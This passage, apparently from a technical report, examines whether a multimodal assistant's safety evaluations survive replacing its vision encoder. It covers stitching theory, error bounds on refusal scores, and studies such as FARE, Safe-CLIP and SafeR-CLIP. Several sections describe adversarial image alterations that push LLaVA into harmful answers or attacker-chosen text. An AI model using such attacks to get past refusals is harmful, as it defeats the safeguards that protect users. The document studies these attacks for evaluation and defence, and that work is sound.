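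Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish that layer's normal features from its features on unrelated pictures, and applied the detectors to stitched features. A detector's AUROC is 0.5 if it can't separate the stitched features from the receiving network's own and 1 if it separates them completely. For task loss matching, many values were close to 1, even though the stitched networks mostly classified very well. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or their counterparts. In some cases, the stitching layer began as the identity map, which reproduces the layer's own features exactly, and training still moved it to features that the detector could separate from them. With direct matching, high accuracy went together with normal-looking features and low accuracy with foreign-looking ones.

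This matters for swaps 2 and 3, which both permit training on a task. After that training, the language model may answer ordinary questions correctly from vectors unlike any it received during the safety evaluation. A good capability score shows that the model can use the new features, but it doesn't show that they resemble the old ones. Bad scores are easier to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two networks are *not* functionally similar, because when it fails, it does so despite being trained directly on the task.

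The last column is a reason to treat the other scores with caution. Between separately trained vision transformers, CKA found the corresponding layer in only 34.81% of cases. That is better than the 8.33% expected from guessing randomly among the 12 blocks, but CKA was far more reliable on the ResNets. Most current vision-language models use a vision transformer as their encoder. Neighbouring transformer blocks may produce similar features, in which case picking the wrong one would be a small mistake. Even so, a developer should not assume that a CKA threshold that works for ResNets means the same thing for transformers.

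### Stricter stitching tests

Two networks can be compatible even if they use different evidence. For example, one classifier might recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass. On photographs of cows in fields, a stitching layer can translate "cow shape" into "grass", and accuracy remains high. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Smith and colleagues that found this kind of compatibility between networks trained to use different visual cues.

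To address this, they fit the stitching layer on synthetic images. For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sending network gives it almost the same features as x. The receiving network's features for the two images might still be quite different. They use the receiving network's own responses to the synthetic images as targets for the stitching layer, then measure agreement on ordinary images. If both networks are insensitive to the same differences between images, the targets are still sensible and agreement stays high. Otherwise, the stitching layer learns a bad translation and agreement falls. By this test, networks trained to resist adversarial alterations are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching work suggested.

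The test assumes that ordinary training images lead to the unique best alignment, so that any deviation after training on synthetic images reflects a real difference between the networks. In practice, the synthetic images match the original features only approximately. The experiments use ResNet-18 classifiers with ten classes, which are very different from a chat assistant.

The concern behind the test applies to any encoder swap, though. Suppose the new encoder gives two images identical features, while the old encoder put them a distance D apart. Any stitching layer, however well fitted, then sends both images to the same vector and cannot recover the distinction between them. By the triangle inequality, that vector's distances to the two old feature vectors add up to at least D, so at least one of the errors is D/2 or more.

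Almudévar and Ortega argue that a good stitching result in one direction isn't enough. Their theory is based on usable information, which is how much a representation reduces the prediction error of a limited class of predictors. They show that if the stitched network has a higher loss than the receiving network even with the best stitching layer, the difference equals the usable information about the task that the receiving network's features contain and the sending network's features lack. For example, if the original system has a cross-entropy loss of 0.50 and the best stitched system has 0.62, the new features lack 0.12 units of usable information that the old ones had.

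Such a gap can be zero in one direction and large in the other. An encoder that captures small print may reproduce everything an older encoder captured, while the older one can't reproduce the small print. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions, divide each stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's, and take the lower ratio as the score. The company needs only the new-to-old direction to keep its old connector working. Failure in the opposite direction still matters because a retrained connector, as in swap 3, might pass the extra information to the language model.

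Under their theory, two representations that are equally good for a detailed task are also equally good for any coarser task whose answer follows from the detailed one. In CIFAR-100, for instance, each of the 100 classes belongs to one of 20 broader classes. Similarity was consistently higher on the broader classes, apart from rare violations that they attribute to noise. But a refusal decision doesn't follow from a list of the objects in a picture, so two encoders could support identical object naming and still differ in how they represent a handwritten note that makes the request dangerous.

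The proofs rely on idealized conditions. The proof that two-way stitching is equivalent to equal information assumes that the receiving network uses its features optimally. The theorem that matching features imply matching performance requires a lossless map between them, deterministic encoders, and a class of maps closed under composition (applying one allowed map after another gives another allowed map). The experiments covered 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers, but no transformers.

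Another theorem turns feature error into a limit on average task error. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, consider a linear stitching layer and a receiving network whose output changes by at most κ times any change in its input. Let R be the original system's mean squared error on a task and A the mean squared error of the best linear map from new features to old ones. Then the best stitched system's error R′ satisfies

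R′ ≤ R + κ²A + 2κ√(AR).

The right-hand side is a perfect square, so the bound can be written as √R′ ≤ √R + κ√A. With R = 0.25, κ = 4 and A = 0.09, this gives √R′ ≤ 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the bound allows R′ to be as high as 2.89, more than eleven times the original error. A is an unnormalized relative of CKA, and Insulla and colleagues use this relation to connect stitching to kernel alignment. They note that the implication runs only from alignment to stitching, since networks can stitch well without aligned features. The theorem covers squared error, whereas chat models generate text. It also concerns averages over the distribution of images, so it can't rule out a flip on a particular request.

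### Do the scores predict test results?

Balogh and Jelasity also checked how well each similarity score tracks the usefulness of a network's features, which they measured by the accuracy of a linear classifier, or probe, trained on those features. In one test they progressively removed information from a layer and checked whether the score fell along with probe accuracy. In another they compared blocks across separately trained copies of a network, where a good score should reflect differences in probe accuracy but not differences that come only from the starting weights.

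For vision transformers trained on ImageNet, CKA had a rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy of 0.75 in the first test, which removed information, and 0.86 in the second, which compared separately trained copies. The accuracy of a network stitched by direct matching had a correlation of 0.92 in both. The remaining matching error, which a developer can calculate without running the receiving network, had a correlation of 0.90 in the first test but only 0.64 in the second. For ImageNet ResNets, its correlation in the second test was not statistically significant. So it seems worth the extra compute to run the whole stitched system instead of relying on the matching error.

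In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy approached 1 as the R² between their features approached 1. But many pairs with low R² also kept their accuracy, so a low score did not show that accuracy would be lost. Almudévar and Ortega also found that CKA closely tracked an R² based on rotation and rescaling, sharing 94% of its variance, but only for simple fully connected networks.

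*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a test inside a vision-language model. It fine-tuned CLIP to resist altered images and put the result into LLaVA as a drop-in replacement for the original encoder. Its method, FARE, trains the new encoder to keep its features close to the original's even when the image is altered. An older method, TeCoA, trains on ImageNet labels without regard to the original features. The 2 or 4 in each encoder's name indicates the strength of the alterations used in training. On 500 ImageNet images, the mean squared distance from the original features was 32.7 for FARE-2, 47.6 for FARE-4, 236.9 for TeCoA-2 and 292.7 for TeCoA-4.

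LLaVA's average score on four captioning and question-answering tests fell in that order. The size of the fall was harder to predict, because increasing the distance from 32.7 to 47.6 lowered the score more than increasing it from 47.6 to 236.9. The comparison also covered only four encoders, and the distances describe a summary vector that LLaVA doesn't read. The one test with harmful requests used 40 prompts, too few to establish whether feature distance predicts refusals, and the larger comparison by Yang and colleagues had no refusal tests.

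Some researchers expect encoders to become more alike as they improve, which would make swaps safer over time. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Insulla and colleagues summarize it, larger and more capable networks develop increasingly similar representations, which converge on an accurate description of reality. Huh and colleagues supported this with measures close to kernel alignment, and the idea fits the success of stitching between networks trained in quite different ways. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues point to earlier criticism that similarity measures like these overestimate similarity when unrelated features happen to be correlated, and that they take no account of how the network uses its features or which differences between images it ignores. Almudévar and Ortega add that the degree of similarity depends on which maps the comparison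 allows, so two encoders can look nearly identical when any affine map is allowed but distinct when only rotations are. Even if the hypothesis is right about the long-run trend, it doesn't limit how much the two encoders in a particular swap can differ.

### From feature error to a refusal score

A stronger conclusion is possible for a single image if the language model doesn't react too sharply to small changes in its input. For a fixed question, let r(z) be a refusal score that the old connector and language model calculate from features z. It could be the log-odds that a reply begins with a refusal, with the assistant refusing whenever r is above 0. The score is L-Lipschitz if

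|r(u) − r(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖

for every pair of feature vectors u and v. In other words, moving the features by some distance changes the score by at most L times that distance.

Now suppose that the new features of an image, after any stitching layer, lie within e of the old ones, so that ‖s(g′(x)) − g(x)‖ ≤ e. Putting these two vectors in place of u and v gives

|r(s(g′(x))) − r(g(x))| ≤ L‖s(g′(x)) − g(x)‖ ≤ Le.

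With L = 4 and e = 0.3, the refusal score can change by at most 1.2. A request that the old system refused with a score of 2.0 will still score at least 0.8, so the new system will also refuse it. A request with a score of 0.5 could fall as low as −0.7, and the new system would then answer it. The new system may also still refuse it, since the inequality gives only the largest possible change. The company's borderline requests are likely to have small margins, so they are the ones this guarantee will most often fail to cover.

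For a drop-in swap, the same argument works without s. When the developer has retrained the connector, as in swap 3, the comparison must use the connector's output instead. Then e bounds the distance between c′(g′(x)) and c(g(x)), and L describes the language model alone. The argument fails after swap 4 because the function r has changed as well.

Finding a valid L is the hard part. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives a valid L if every layer has such a constant, but the product grows quickly. If each of 28 layers had a constant of 1.5, the product would be about 85,000, and e would have to be below 0.000024 to protect a margin of 2.0. Measuring how sharply the score changes around some test images gives a smaller number, but this is only a lower bound on L, because the score may change more sharply somewhere untested.

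The size of e also depends on whether the developer measures the error per vector or across the whole picture. LLaVA's connector receives 576 vectors for each picture, and the L in the formula applies to all of them together. If each vector is off by 0.3, the total distance is 0.3 × √576 = 7.2. With L = 4, the limit on the score's movement becomes 28.8, so a margin of 2.0 no longer rules out a change in behaviour.

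### A bound for fine-tuned CLIP encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues prove a guarantee that avoids the need for L by considering a simpler system. CLIP on its own can classify a picture by comparing its features with the features of several captions and choosing the caption with the highest cosine similarity. If t is a caption's feature vector, their Theorem 3.1 is

|cos(g′(x), t) − cos(g(x), t)| ≤ min(2/‖g(x)‖, 2/‖g′(x)‖) · ‖g′(x) − g(x)‖.

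The proof starts by scaling all the vectors to length 1. The change in cosine is the dot product of t with the difference between the two scaled image vectors, so it can't exceed the length of that difference. The factor of 2 appears because the original image vectors can differ in both direction and length, and the proof allows the full distance ‖g′(x) − g(x)‖ for each.

For FARE-4, the reported mean squared distance of 47.6 corresponds to a typical distance of √47.6, or about 6.9. If we assume that the original feature vector has length 15 and the new one is at most that long, the limit on the change in cosine is 2 × 6.9 / 15, or 0.92. Cosines range from −1 to 1, and each caption's cosine could move by up to 0.92 in either direction, so the theorem would allow nearly any classification to change. With this encoder, however, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.9% to 70.4%. At the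 same distance, the feature vector would need a length of 276 to bring the limit down to 0.05.

The limit is loose partly because of how it was proved. A vector within 6.9 of a vector of length 15 can differ from it in direction by at most about 27 degrees, which changes the cosine with a fixed caption by at most 0.47. Accounting for this geometry roughly halves the limit. The remaining looseness is harder to remove, because any such limit has to allow for the encoder's output moving in the worst direction for a given caption.

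The theorem also applies little to LLaVA, whose connector uses the raw features, including their length, which cosine similarity ignores. FARE's squared distance penalizes changes in length, but its training loss covers only the class token, a single vector that summarizes the picture. LLaVA instead uses all the patch vectors from an earlier layer. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including every token in the loss took more memory and compute without improving benchmark results, but this doesn't limit how far the patch vectors moved.

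### Averages and worst cases

In the Lipschitz formula, e must be a distance that no relevant image exceeds, so 6.9 is the wrong value to use. It is the square root of 47.6, which is an average of squared distances over 500 images. That average implies only that at most a quarter of the images moved by 13.8 or more. The average would also be 47.6 if 499 images had not moved at all and the last had moved by 154.

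Taking the largest measured distance instead is an improvement, but it only covers the images in the sample. If later images come from the same source as the 500 measured ones, the chance that the next image's distance exceeds the largest so far is at most 1 in 501. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million images a day could receive about 2,000 such images daily. The calculation fails if the images come from a different source, as those in severe-harm requests usually do when the sample is ImageNet. The behaviour of encoders on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a separate problem.

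For the company's own 1,500 requests, the developer could measure the distance for each image instead of relying on a worst case, but it's simpler to send the requests to the new system and read the replies, which gives exact results without an estimate of L. A bound would be most valuable for untested images, but e is hardest to establish for those.

### What happens to a formal certificate

A formal certificate covers every altered image x′ within a distance ε of some image x, including untested ones, but only for the system whose weights the proof used. The old and new systems might agree on every image in the evaluation and still disagree on an untested image within ε of one of those images.

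The developer can reuse the old proof only if it established a margin, not just the decision, and only by also proving something about the new encoder. Suppose the certificate shows that the old refusal score is at least m for every x′ in the range. Suppose the developer also has a valid L and proves that the new features, after any stitching, stay within e of the old ones for every x′ in the same range. Then the new score is at least m − Le throughout the range, and the refusal is certified again if m is greater than Le.

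Measuring e on unaltered pictures doesn't supply the missing proof, as figures from Schlarmann and colleagues illustrate. They altered pictures by up to 4/255 per colour value, searching for the changes that put each encoder's features as far as possible from the original encoder's features for the unaltered picture. The mean squared distance reached 903.8 for the original encoder and 81.9 for FARE-4, or typical distances of about 30 and 9. If the search came close to the true maximum, FARE-4's distance should also be no more than about 9 on the altered pictures where the original encoder's was 30. The two encoders' features must then differ by at least 21 on those pictures, three times their typical difference of 6.9 on unaltered ones.

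That disagreement is deliberate, since FARE is meant to behave differently from the original encoder under attack. But a developer who measured 6.9 on clean images and applied it to the whole certified range would be wrong by a factor of three, even though the new encoder was trained to imitate the old one. With a foreign encoder, no one has even tried to keep it close to the original on altered images.

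Certificates about text-only requests carry over after swaps 1, 2 and 3, like other text-only results, but need new proofs after swap 4.

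## Measured results of swapping the encoder

Error bounds are too loose to predict an assistant's replies, so the most useful evidence about encoder swaps comes from experiments that replaced an encoder and measured how the system then behaved. Several teams have done this without changing the language model. Most wanted an encoder that resists attacks or ignores explicit content and weren't testing whether an old safety evaluation still held, so they measured capability fairly well but barely measured refusals.

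### A drop-in swap in LLaVA

A clean test of a drop-in swap comes from the 2024 work by Schlarmann and colleagues, who wanted LLaVA to resist altered images without retraining it. Their encoder, FARE, is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP. For each training picture x, fine-tuning minimizes

max ‖g′(z) − g(x)‖²,

where g is the original encoder, g′ is the new one, and the maximum is over every picture z whose colour values all lie within ε of those in x. FARE-2 uses ε = 2/255 and FARE-4 uses 4/255.

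The unaltered picture x is one of the permitted pictures z, so the loss is at least ‖g′(x) − g(x)‖². Minimizing it therefore keeps the new features close to the old encoder's features for x, whether or not the picture is altered. For example, suppose the old encoder outputs (1, 0) for a picture, and the worst permitted alteration changes this to (−1, 2). The old encoder's loss on that picture is 4 + 4 = 8. A fine-tuned encoder might output (1, 0.1) for the unaltered picture and, at worst, (0.8, 0.3) for an altered one. Its loss would be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and the connector would receive roughly its usual input for both pictures.

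TeCoA, the older method that ignores the original features, uses cosine similarity in its loss. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that multiplying each feature vector by a different positive number would not change this loss. A developer could fix the resulting mismatch in vector length by retraining the connector, but that would turn swap 1 into swap 3.

Fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet and used about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B without changing the connector or language model. The table shows the results. CIDEr, the captioning score, measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentages, except for the averages, which combine two captioning tests with two question-answering tests.

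| Test | Original CLIP | FARE-2 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four tests, unaltered images | 76.2 | 71.1 | 65.0 |
| Same four tests, images altered by up to 2/255 | 2.3 | 33.2 | 36.2 |
| Same four tests, images altered by up to 4/255 | 1.0 | 20.1 | 26.3 |
| COCO captions (CIDEr), unaltered | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 |
| VQAv2 (general questions), unaltered | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images), unaltered | 37.1 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
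| POPE (imagined objects), F1 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 |
| Science questions with images | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

The swap achieved its purpose, since LLaVA was almost useless on altered images with the original encoder but kept some of its ability with FARE. It also reduced capability on unaltered images, even though FARE's training is designed specifically to preserve the old features. FARE-4 lowered the average by 15%. Accuracy fell by only 3% of its original value on science questions, but by 26% on reading text. For a developer whose severe-harm requests include photographed instructions, the drop in reading accuracy matters more than the average.

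The drop in scores also depended on the model that received the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues put the same encoders into OpenFlamingo 9B, which has a different language model and a different way of feeding it image features. The average score on the same four tests fell from 53.0 to 51.4 with FARE-2 and to 47.5 with FARE-4. These are losses of 3% and 10%, compared with 7% and 15% in LLaVA. So a result from one vision-language model is only a rough guide to how the same encoder will affect another.

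Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA with each new encoder on COCO pictures they had altered to attack the original LLaVA. The original system had scored 3.1 on these pictures. LLaVA scored 115.5 with FARE-2 and 105.3 with FARE-4, about as well as on unaltered pictures. But when they altered the pictures afresh to attack each new encoder, with the same limit of 4/255, the scores were only 31.0 with FARE-2 and 40.9 with FARE-4. Reusing the old attack images greatly overstated the robustness of the new systems and ranked the two encoders in the wrong order.

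### Harmful answers after the swap

Schlarmann and colleagues also gave LLaVA 40 harmful text prompts together with an image and counted the harmful answers. On unaltered images, LLaVA gave 12 with the original encoder and 13 with FARE-4, but the counts for each type of request differed more between the two encoders.

| Type of request | Prompts | Harmful answers, original CLIP | Harmful answers, FARE-4 |
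|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on people's identity | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Disinformation | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Crime | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Threats to humanity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 13 |

After the encoder swap, the number of prompts that drew harmful answers rose from 12 to 13 out of 40, but at least five prompts must have changed outcome. At least three disinformation prompts must have gone from a harmless answer to a harmful one, and at least two prompts of other types must have gone the other way. As many as 25 prompts could have changed, if none drew a harmful answer both before and after the swap. Some of the changes may come from ordinary randomness between runs, which these totals can't separate from the effect of the encoder.

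Forty prompts are also too few to show that the two systems are equally safe, since a difference of one prompt is consistent with a sizeable change in either direction. LLaVA is a poor stand-in for the company's assistant. The original LLaVA already gave harmful answers to 30% of the forty prompts, while the assistant failed none of its 1,000 severe-harm requests, so the swap had less safe behaviour to disrupt in LLaVA.

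The results were much clearer when the images had been altered to provoke harmful answers. At the smallest alteration tested, LLaVA gave 24 harmful answers out of 40 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE-4. At the largest, it gave 36 and 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because better attacks may appear. The evaluator's choice of images also affects the conclusion, since FARE-4 clearly helped on altered images but the data don't show an improvement on unaltered ones.

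Another test checked whether altered images could make LLaVA output a particular text, such as false financial advice. It used six texts, with 25 images for each. With alterations of up to 4/255, the original system produced the intended text all 150 times, the FARE-2 system three times, and the FARE-4 system never. This is strong evidence that the FARE systems resist this attack at this strength. It has little bearing on refusals, because the original images and the questions were harmless.

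### Robust encoders that no longer match CLIP

Later work on robust encoders has partly moved away from drop-in replacements. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes two successors to FARE that can still replace CLIP in this way. Sim-CLIP keeps the new features close to CLIP's, as FARE does. AdPO trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject the outputs that altered images produce. Malik and colleagues argue that staying compatible with CLIP limits how robust any such encoder can become.

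They therefore dropped the requirement. They took encoders that other researchers had trained on altered images from the start, connected them to LLaVA's language model, and ran LLaVA's usual two training stages. This is swap 4, so even text-only safety results would no longer carry over. Under strong attacks, the resulting systems scored 28 CIDEr points higher on captioning and 11.7% higher in accuracy on questions about images than systems with drop-in robust encoders.

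The size of the gain doesn't show how much of it came from dropping the compatibility requirement, because several things changed at once. The strongest new encoders had received far more training on altered images than FARE, using picture-caption pairs collected from the web, and the language model could adapt to these encoders.

Retraining everything takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues first screened the candidates with something close to direct matching. For each candidate encoder g′ they fitted a single matrix W to minimize the average of

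1 − cos(g(x), W g′(x)),

where g is CLIP's encoder. They then used the mapped features to classify altered pictures in the way CLIP does, by comparing them with captions. Encoders whose earlier training on altered images had included captions did well, while those trained on altered ImageNet pictures alone did noticeably worse. Malik and colleagues report that this check predicts which encoders will make a fully trained vision-language model robust. A linear map to the old encoder can therefore help a developer choose a replacement, but the prediction concerns robustness after retraining, and says nothing about whether the new system will refuse the same requests as the old one.

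One experiment kept LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder and trained the connector and language model on altered images, which was meant to make LLaVA robust. Performance got worse on both altered and unaltered images. The same training helped when it started from a robust encoder, adding 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in question-answering accuracy. So at least in these experiments, the language model could not make up for an encoder whose features were easy to disturb.

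Preprocessing mattered about as much as the encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to each image before passing it to the ordinary encoder, performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker in this test had the model's weights but didn't know about the transformations. If a developer changed the preprocessing and the encoder at the same time, nobody could tell from a robustness score which change was responsible.

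### Encoders trained to differ on unsafe images

FARE is trained to match the old encoder on all ordinary images. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tuned CLIP to match its old features on safe images and depart from them on unsafe ones. The training data consist of about 165,000 sets, each containing an ordinary photograph, its caption, and unsafe versions of both produced by generative models. The unsafe versions cover 20 categories, including nudity, violence, drug use and weapons.

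For a safe image v and its unsafe counterpart v*, the part of the loss that compares images with images is

−cos(g′(v), g(v)) − cos(g′(v*), g(v)).

The first term is lowest when the new encoder's features for the safe image point in the same direction as the old encoder's. The second is lowest when the new encoder's features for the unsafe image are like the old encoder's features for the *safe* image. If training worked perfectly, a picture of a table with a handgun on it would produce the same features as a picture of the same table without the handgun. Other terms compare images with captions in the same way.

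Poppi and colleagues then replaced the encoder in several versions of LLaVA and asked each system to describe real photographs, with 1,000 taken from each of three sources. Two of the sources, NudeNet and a list of web addresses, supplied nudity and pornography. The third, a psychology database called SMID, supplied pictures of harm, discrimination and other moral wrongs. GPT-3.5 classified each description as safe or unsafe, and an automated service called the Perspective API scored its toxicity.

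| System | Unsafe descriptions, NudeNet (%) | Toxicity, NudeNet | Unsafe descriptions, SMID (%) | Toxicity, SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 2 13B | 62.6 → 26.7 | 38.6 → 16.5 | 22.2 → 11.7 | 4.7 → 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 69.2 → 15.1 | 34.6 → 9.5 | 23.3 → 7.6 | 4.7 → 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 65.8 → 12.3 | 29.5 → 7.4 | 19.5 → 4.8 | 4.6 → 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 66.4 → 10.0 | 30.5 → 8.9 | 24.6 → 11.7 | 6.7 → 5.7 |

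Replacing the encoder changed the model's behaviour on unsafe images much more than its scores on ordinary benchmarks. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the rate of unsafe descriptions on NudeNet fell by 54 points. Accuracy fell from 35.1% to 33.1% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, and from 54.8% to 50.4% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. The F1 score on POPE fell from 85.9 to 80.6. A developer who ran only the ordinary benchmarks would see a slightly weaker model and miss the large change in how it responds to unsafe images.

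Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, tried to keep the safety effect while losing less capability. They found that many of the pairs in Safe-CLIP's training data matched badly. One unsafe caption, about a gun on a table next to a child, had a caption about a cake as its safe counterpart. Forcing such unlike things together distorts the feature space more than necessary, so Yousaf and colleagues used the closest safe caption in the whole dataset instead. They also changed the loss that compares images with captions. If t* stands for the features of the unsafe caption and t for those of the closest safe one, the new loss for an unsafe image v* is

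log(1 + exp(cos(g′(v*), t*) − cos(g′(v*), t))).

The new loss falls as the image moves away from its unsafe caption and towards the safe one. The old loss also pushed the image away from every other safe caption in the training batch, even those that fit it. The last change was to start training with the pairs whose captions were most alike and add harder pairs later.

Used alone as classifiers, CLIP averaged 74.3% accuracy on 11 datasets, Safe-CLIP 52.2% and SafeR-CLIP 60.2%. Yousaf and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA with no further training and repeated the description test, this time with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. They also included a control, a CLIP encoder fine-tuned only to preserve its behaviour on the safe half of the data. The last two columns of the table show scores for descriptions of ordinary pictures, where higher is better.

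| Encoder in LLaVA | Unsafe, NudeNet (%) | Toxicity, NudeNet | Unsafe, SMID (%) | METEOR, ordinary pictures | SPICE, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 26.1 | 15.3 |
| Control, safe data only | 66.8 | 29.2 | 17.0 | 25.7 | 15.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 31.5 | 16.4 | 8.8 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 25.4 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 25.2 | 14.5 |

The control is the most informative row for an ordinary encoder update because its training included no unsafe images and wasn't designed to change how the system handles them. LLaVA's descriptions of ordinary pictures scored almost the same as before, but the rate of unsafe descriptions fell by 7.2 points on SMID (nearly a third) and by 8.7 points on NudeNet, so at least 8.7% of the NudeNet pictures must have gone from an unsafe description to a safe one. The control didn't perfectly match the original encoder on ordinary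 images, since its accuracy as a classifier fell to 67.3%, and the comparison rests on a single training run. Even so, it shows that similar performance on ordinary images doesn't guarantee similar safety results.

The change improved safety, but the control's training did not guarantee this. The loss applied only to safe images, so it did not directly constrain the features of unsafe ones. Another encoder with the same agreement on safe images could have produced more unsafe descriptions than the original.

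The judge also affects these numbers. The original LLaVA had an unsafe rate of 62.6% on NudeNet in the first experiment by Poppi and colleagues and 75.5% in the one by Yousaf and colleagues. The two teams used different judges, and they may also have used different versions of LLaVA or different photographs. The 13-point gap is larger than the effect of the control encoder, so a developer who compared a new score with one from an old report could mistake a change of judge for a change in the model.

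A lower rate of unsafe descriptions doesn't mean that the assistant will refuse more harmful requests. The systems were describing explicit photographs, and the new encoder often didn't pass the explicit content on to the language model. In one example from Yousaf and colleagues, LLaVA originally described a man in a cowboy outfit as exposing himself, but with SafeR-CLIP it wrongly described him as leaning against a car in a relaxed moment.

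This could work against an assistant that is supposed to recognize danger. Suppose a user photographs a weapon and asks how to modify "this". If the encoder has learned to represent the weapon as a harmless household object, the language model may have no reason to refuse. It may also lack the information to give a harmful answer, so the outcome could be safe by accident, unless the user's text supplies the missing details. Neither team measured refusals of such requests, so we can't tell from their experiments how often either outcome would occur.

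The method carries over to another type of encoder. Yousaf and colleagues applied it to SigLIP and put the modified encoder into LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer system. The unsafe rate on NudeNet fell from 19.6% to 9.4%. Accuracy on MMBench, a general test, fell from 81.8% to 78.0%, and the POPE score from 89.1 to 87.7. The original unsafe rate of 19.6% was lower than the rate SafeR-CLIP achieved in LLaVA.

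### Replacing the encoder in two robot policies

All the drop-in swaps above used a fine-tuned copy of the old encoder. The closest test of encoders not derived from the old one comes from robotics, where a vision-language-action policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements instead of text. Zeng and She replaced the encoder in two such policies, SmolVLA with 450 million parameters and π0.5 with 3.3 billion, while keeping the language model and the part that produces actions frozen (*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, 2026).

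The experiment covered four encoders, from SigLIP, with 93 million parameters, to RepViT, a network for mobile devices, with 5 million. Each encoder fed into the same wrapper, which averages the encoder's features over a grid to get the number of vectors the policy expects, normalizes them, and passes them through a linear layer. Only the wrapper was trained, for 2,000 steps, which makes this a form of swap 3. There were 40 runs, across two sets of simulated tasks, with two or three random seeds for each combination.

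Zeng and She measured the squared difference between each policy's predicted actions and the actions in recorded demonstrations held out from training. Lower values are better. The column for the original system shows results for the old encoder with its own connection, after the same training procedure.

| Policy and tasks | Original system | SigLIP | DINOv2 | FastViT | RepViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
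| SmolVLA, spatial | 0.0544 | 0.0706 | 0.0734 | 0.0929 | 0.1557 |
| SmolVLA, object | 0.0475 | 0.0628 | 0.0675 | 0.0794 | 0.1351 |
| π0.5, spatial | 0.0440 | 0.0267 | 0.0256 | 0.0283 | 0.0459 |
| π0.5, object | 0.0379 | 0.0215 | 0.0217 | 0.0221 | 0.0357 |

SigLIP was the best replacement on the small policy for both sets of tasks, but not reliably on the large one. There, DINOv2 had a slightly lower error on the spatial tasks, though in one of the three runs it led by only 0.00001. On the object tasks, the top three were within 2.7% of each other, and the order of SigLIP and DINOv2 depended on the seed. RepViT was last everywhere. A trial on a small policy could therefore rule out a bad encoder but not identify the best one for a large policy, and ImageNet accuracy didn't help with that choice either.

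The wrapper had a larger effect than the choice among the leading encoders. When Zeng and She put each policy's *original* encoder behind the wrapper, the error rose by 45 to 56% on SmolVLA and fell by 50 to 52% on π0.5. Applied to the figures in the "Original system" column, these changes would give π0.5's original encoder an error of about 0.021 or 0.022 on the spatial tasks, lower than that of any replacement. The apparent 42% reduction in error from replacing π0.5's encoder would then come from the wrapper, and the new encoders would slightly reduce the improvement. On SmolVLA, SigLIP's error is 30% higher than the original system's but, by the same calculation, lower than that of the original encoder behind the wrapper.

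A developer who makes swap 2 or 3 in a vision-language model could use the same control by running the old encoder through the new connecting parts. If refusals change in that test, the new connecting parts are at least partly responsible, and choosing a different encoder may not fix the problem.

The error also depends on which parts of the model the developer trains. In a smaller experiment, Zeng and She let the new encoders adapt slightly along with the wrapper, which reduced the error by 15 to 22% on SmolVLA and by 9 to 13% on π0.5. These gains were larger than the differences between SigLIP and DINOv2 in the main experiment, so a ranking of encoders holds only for the training procedure that produced it.

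The study's main limit is that it measured offline action error, not whether a robot completed its tasks. The released policies had learned to control a different robot from the simulated one, so their success rate in the simulator was about zero with or without the swap. The average error could be small even if one movement made the robot drop the object. The two policies also differ in much more than size, and Zeng and She don't claim that size explains why the wrapper helped one and hurt the other.

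### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of the studies cited here reports results from a full safety suite run on the same system before and after an encoder swap, with the language model held fixed. For the company in the earlier example, such a suite would cover its 500 borderline requests, its 1,000 severe-harm requests and its tests with altered images. The closest published result comes from the 40 harmful prompts that Schlarmann and colleagues tried on LLaVA. The much larger tests of Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP measured how LLaVA describes explicit photographs, and the robot study had no safety tests.

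The published figures are also totals, which give only a minimum number of flips. To find the actual number, the company would need the old and new replies to every request, and repeated runs of the old system to show how often its replies change from run to run. The studies contain even less information about harmless requests that a new encoder might cause an assistant to refuse. An encoder that made a kitchen knife look more like a weapon could raise the refusal rate on the borderline set, and a safety team that counted only harmful answers would record this as an improvement.

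## Why image input can weaken refusals learned from text

A language model may refuse a typed harmful request but answer the same request when an image comes with it. In open models like LLaVA, nearly all of the safety training happened on text, before anyone connected a vision encoder. A good refusal rate for the language model alone therefore isn't enough to predict how the combined system will behave.

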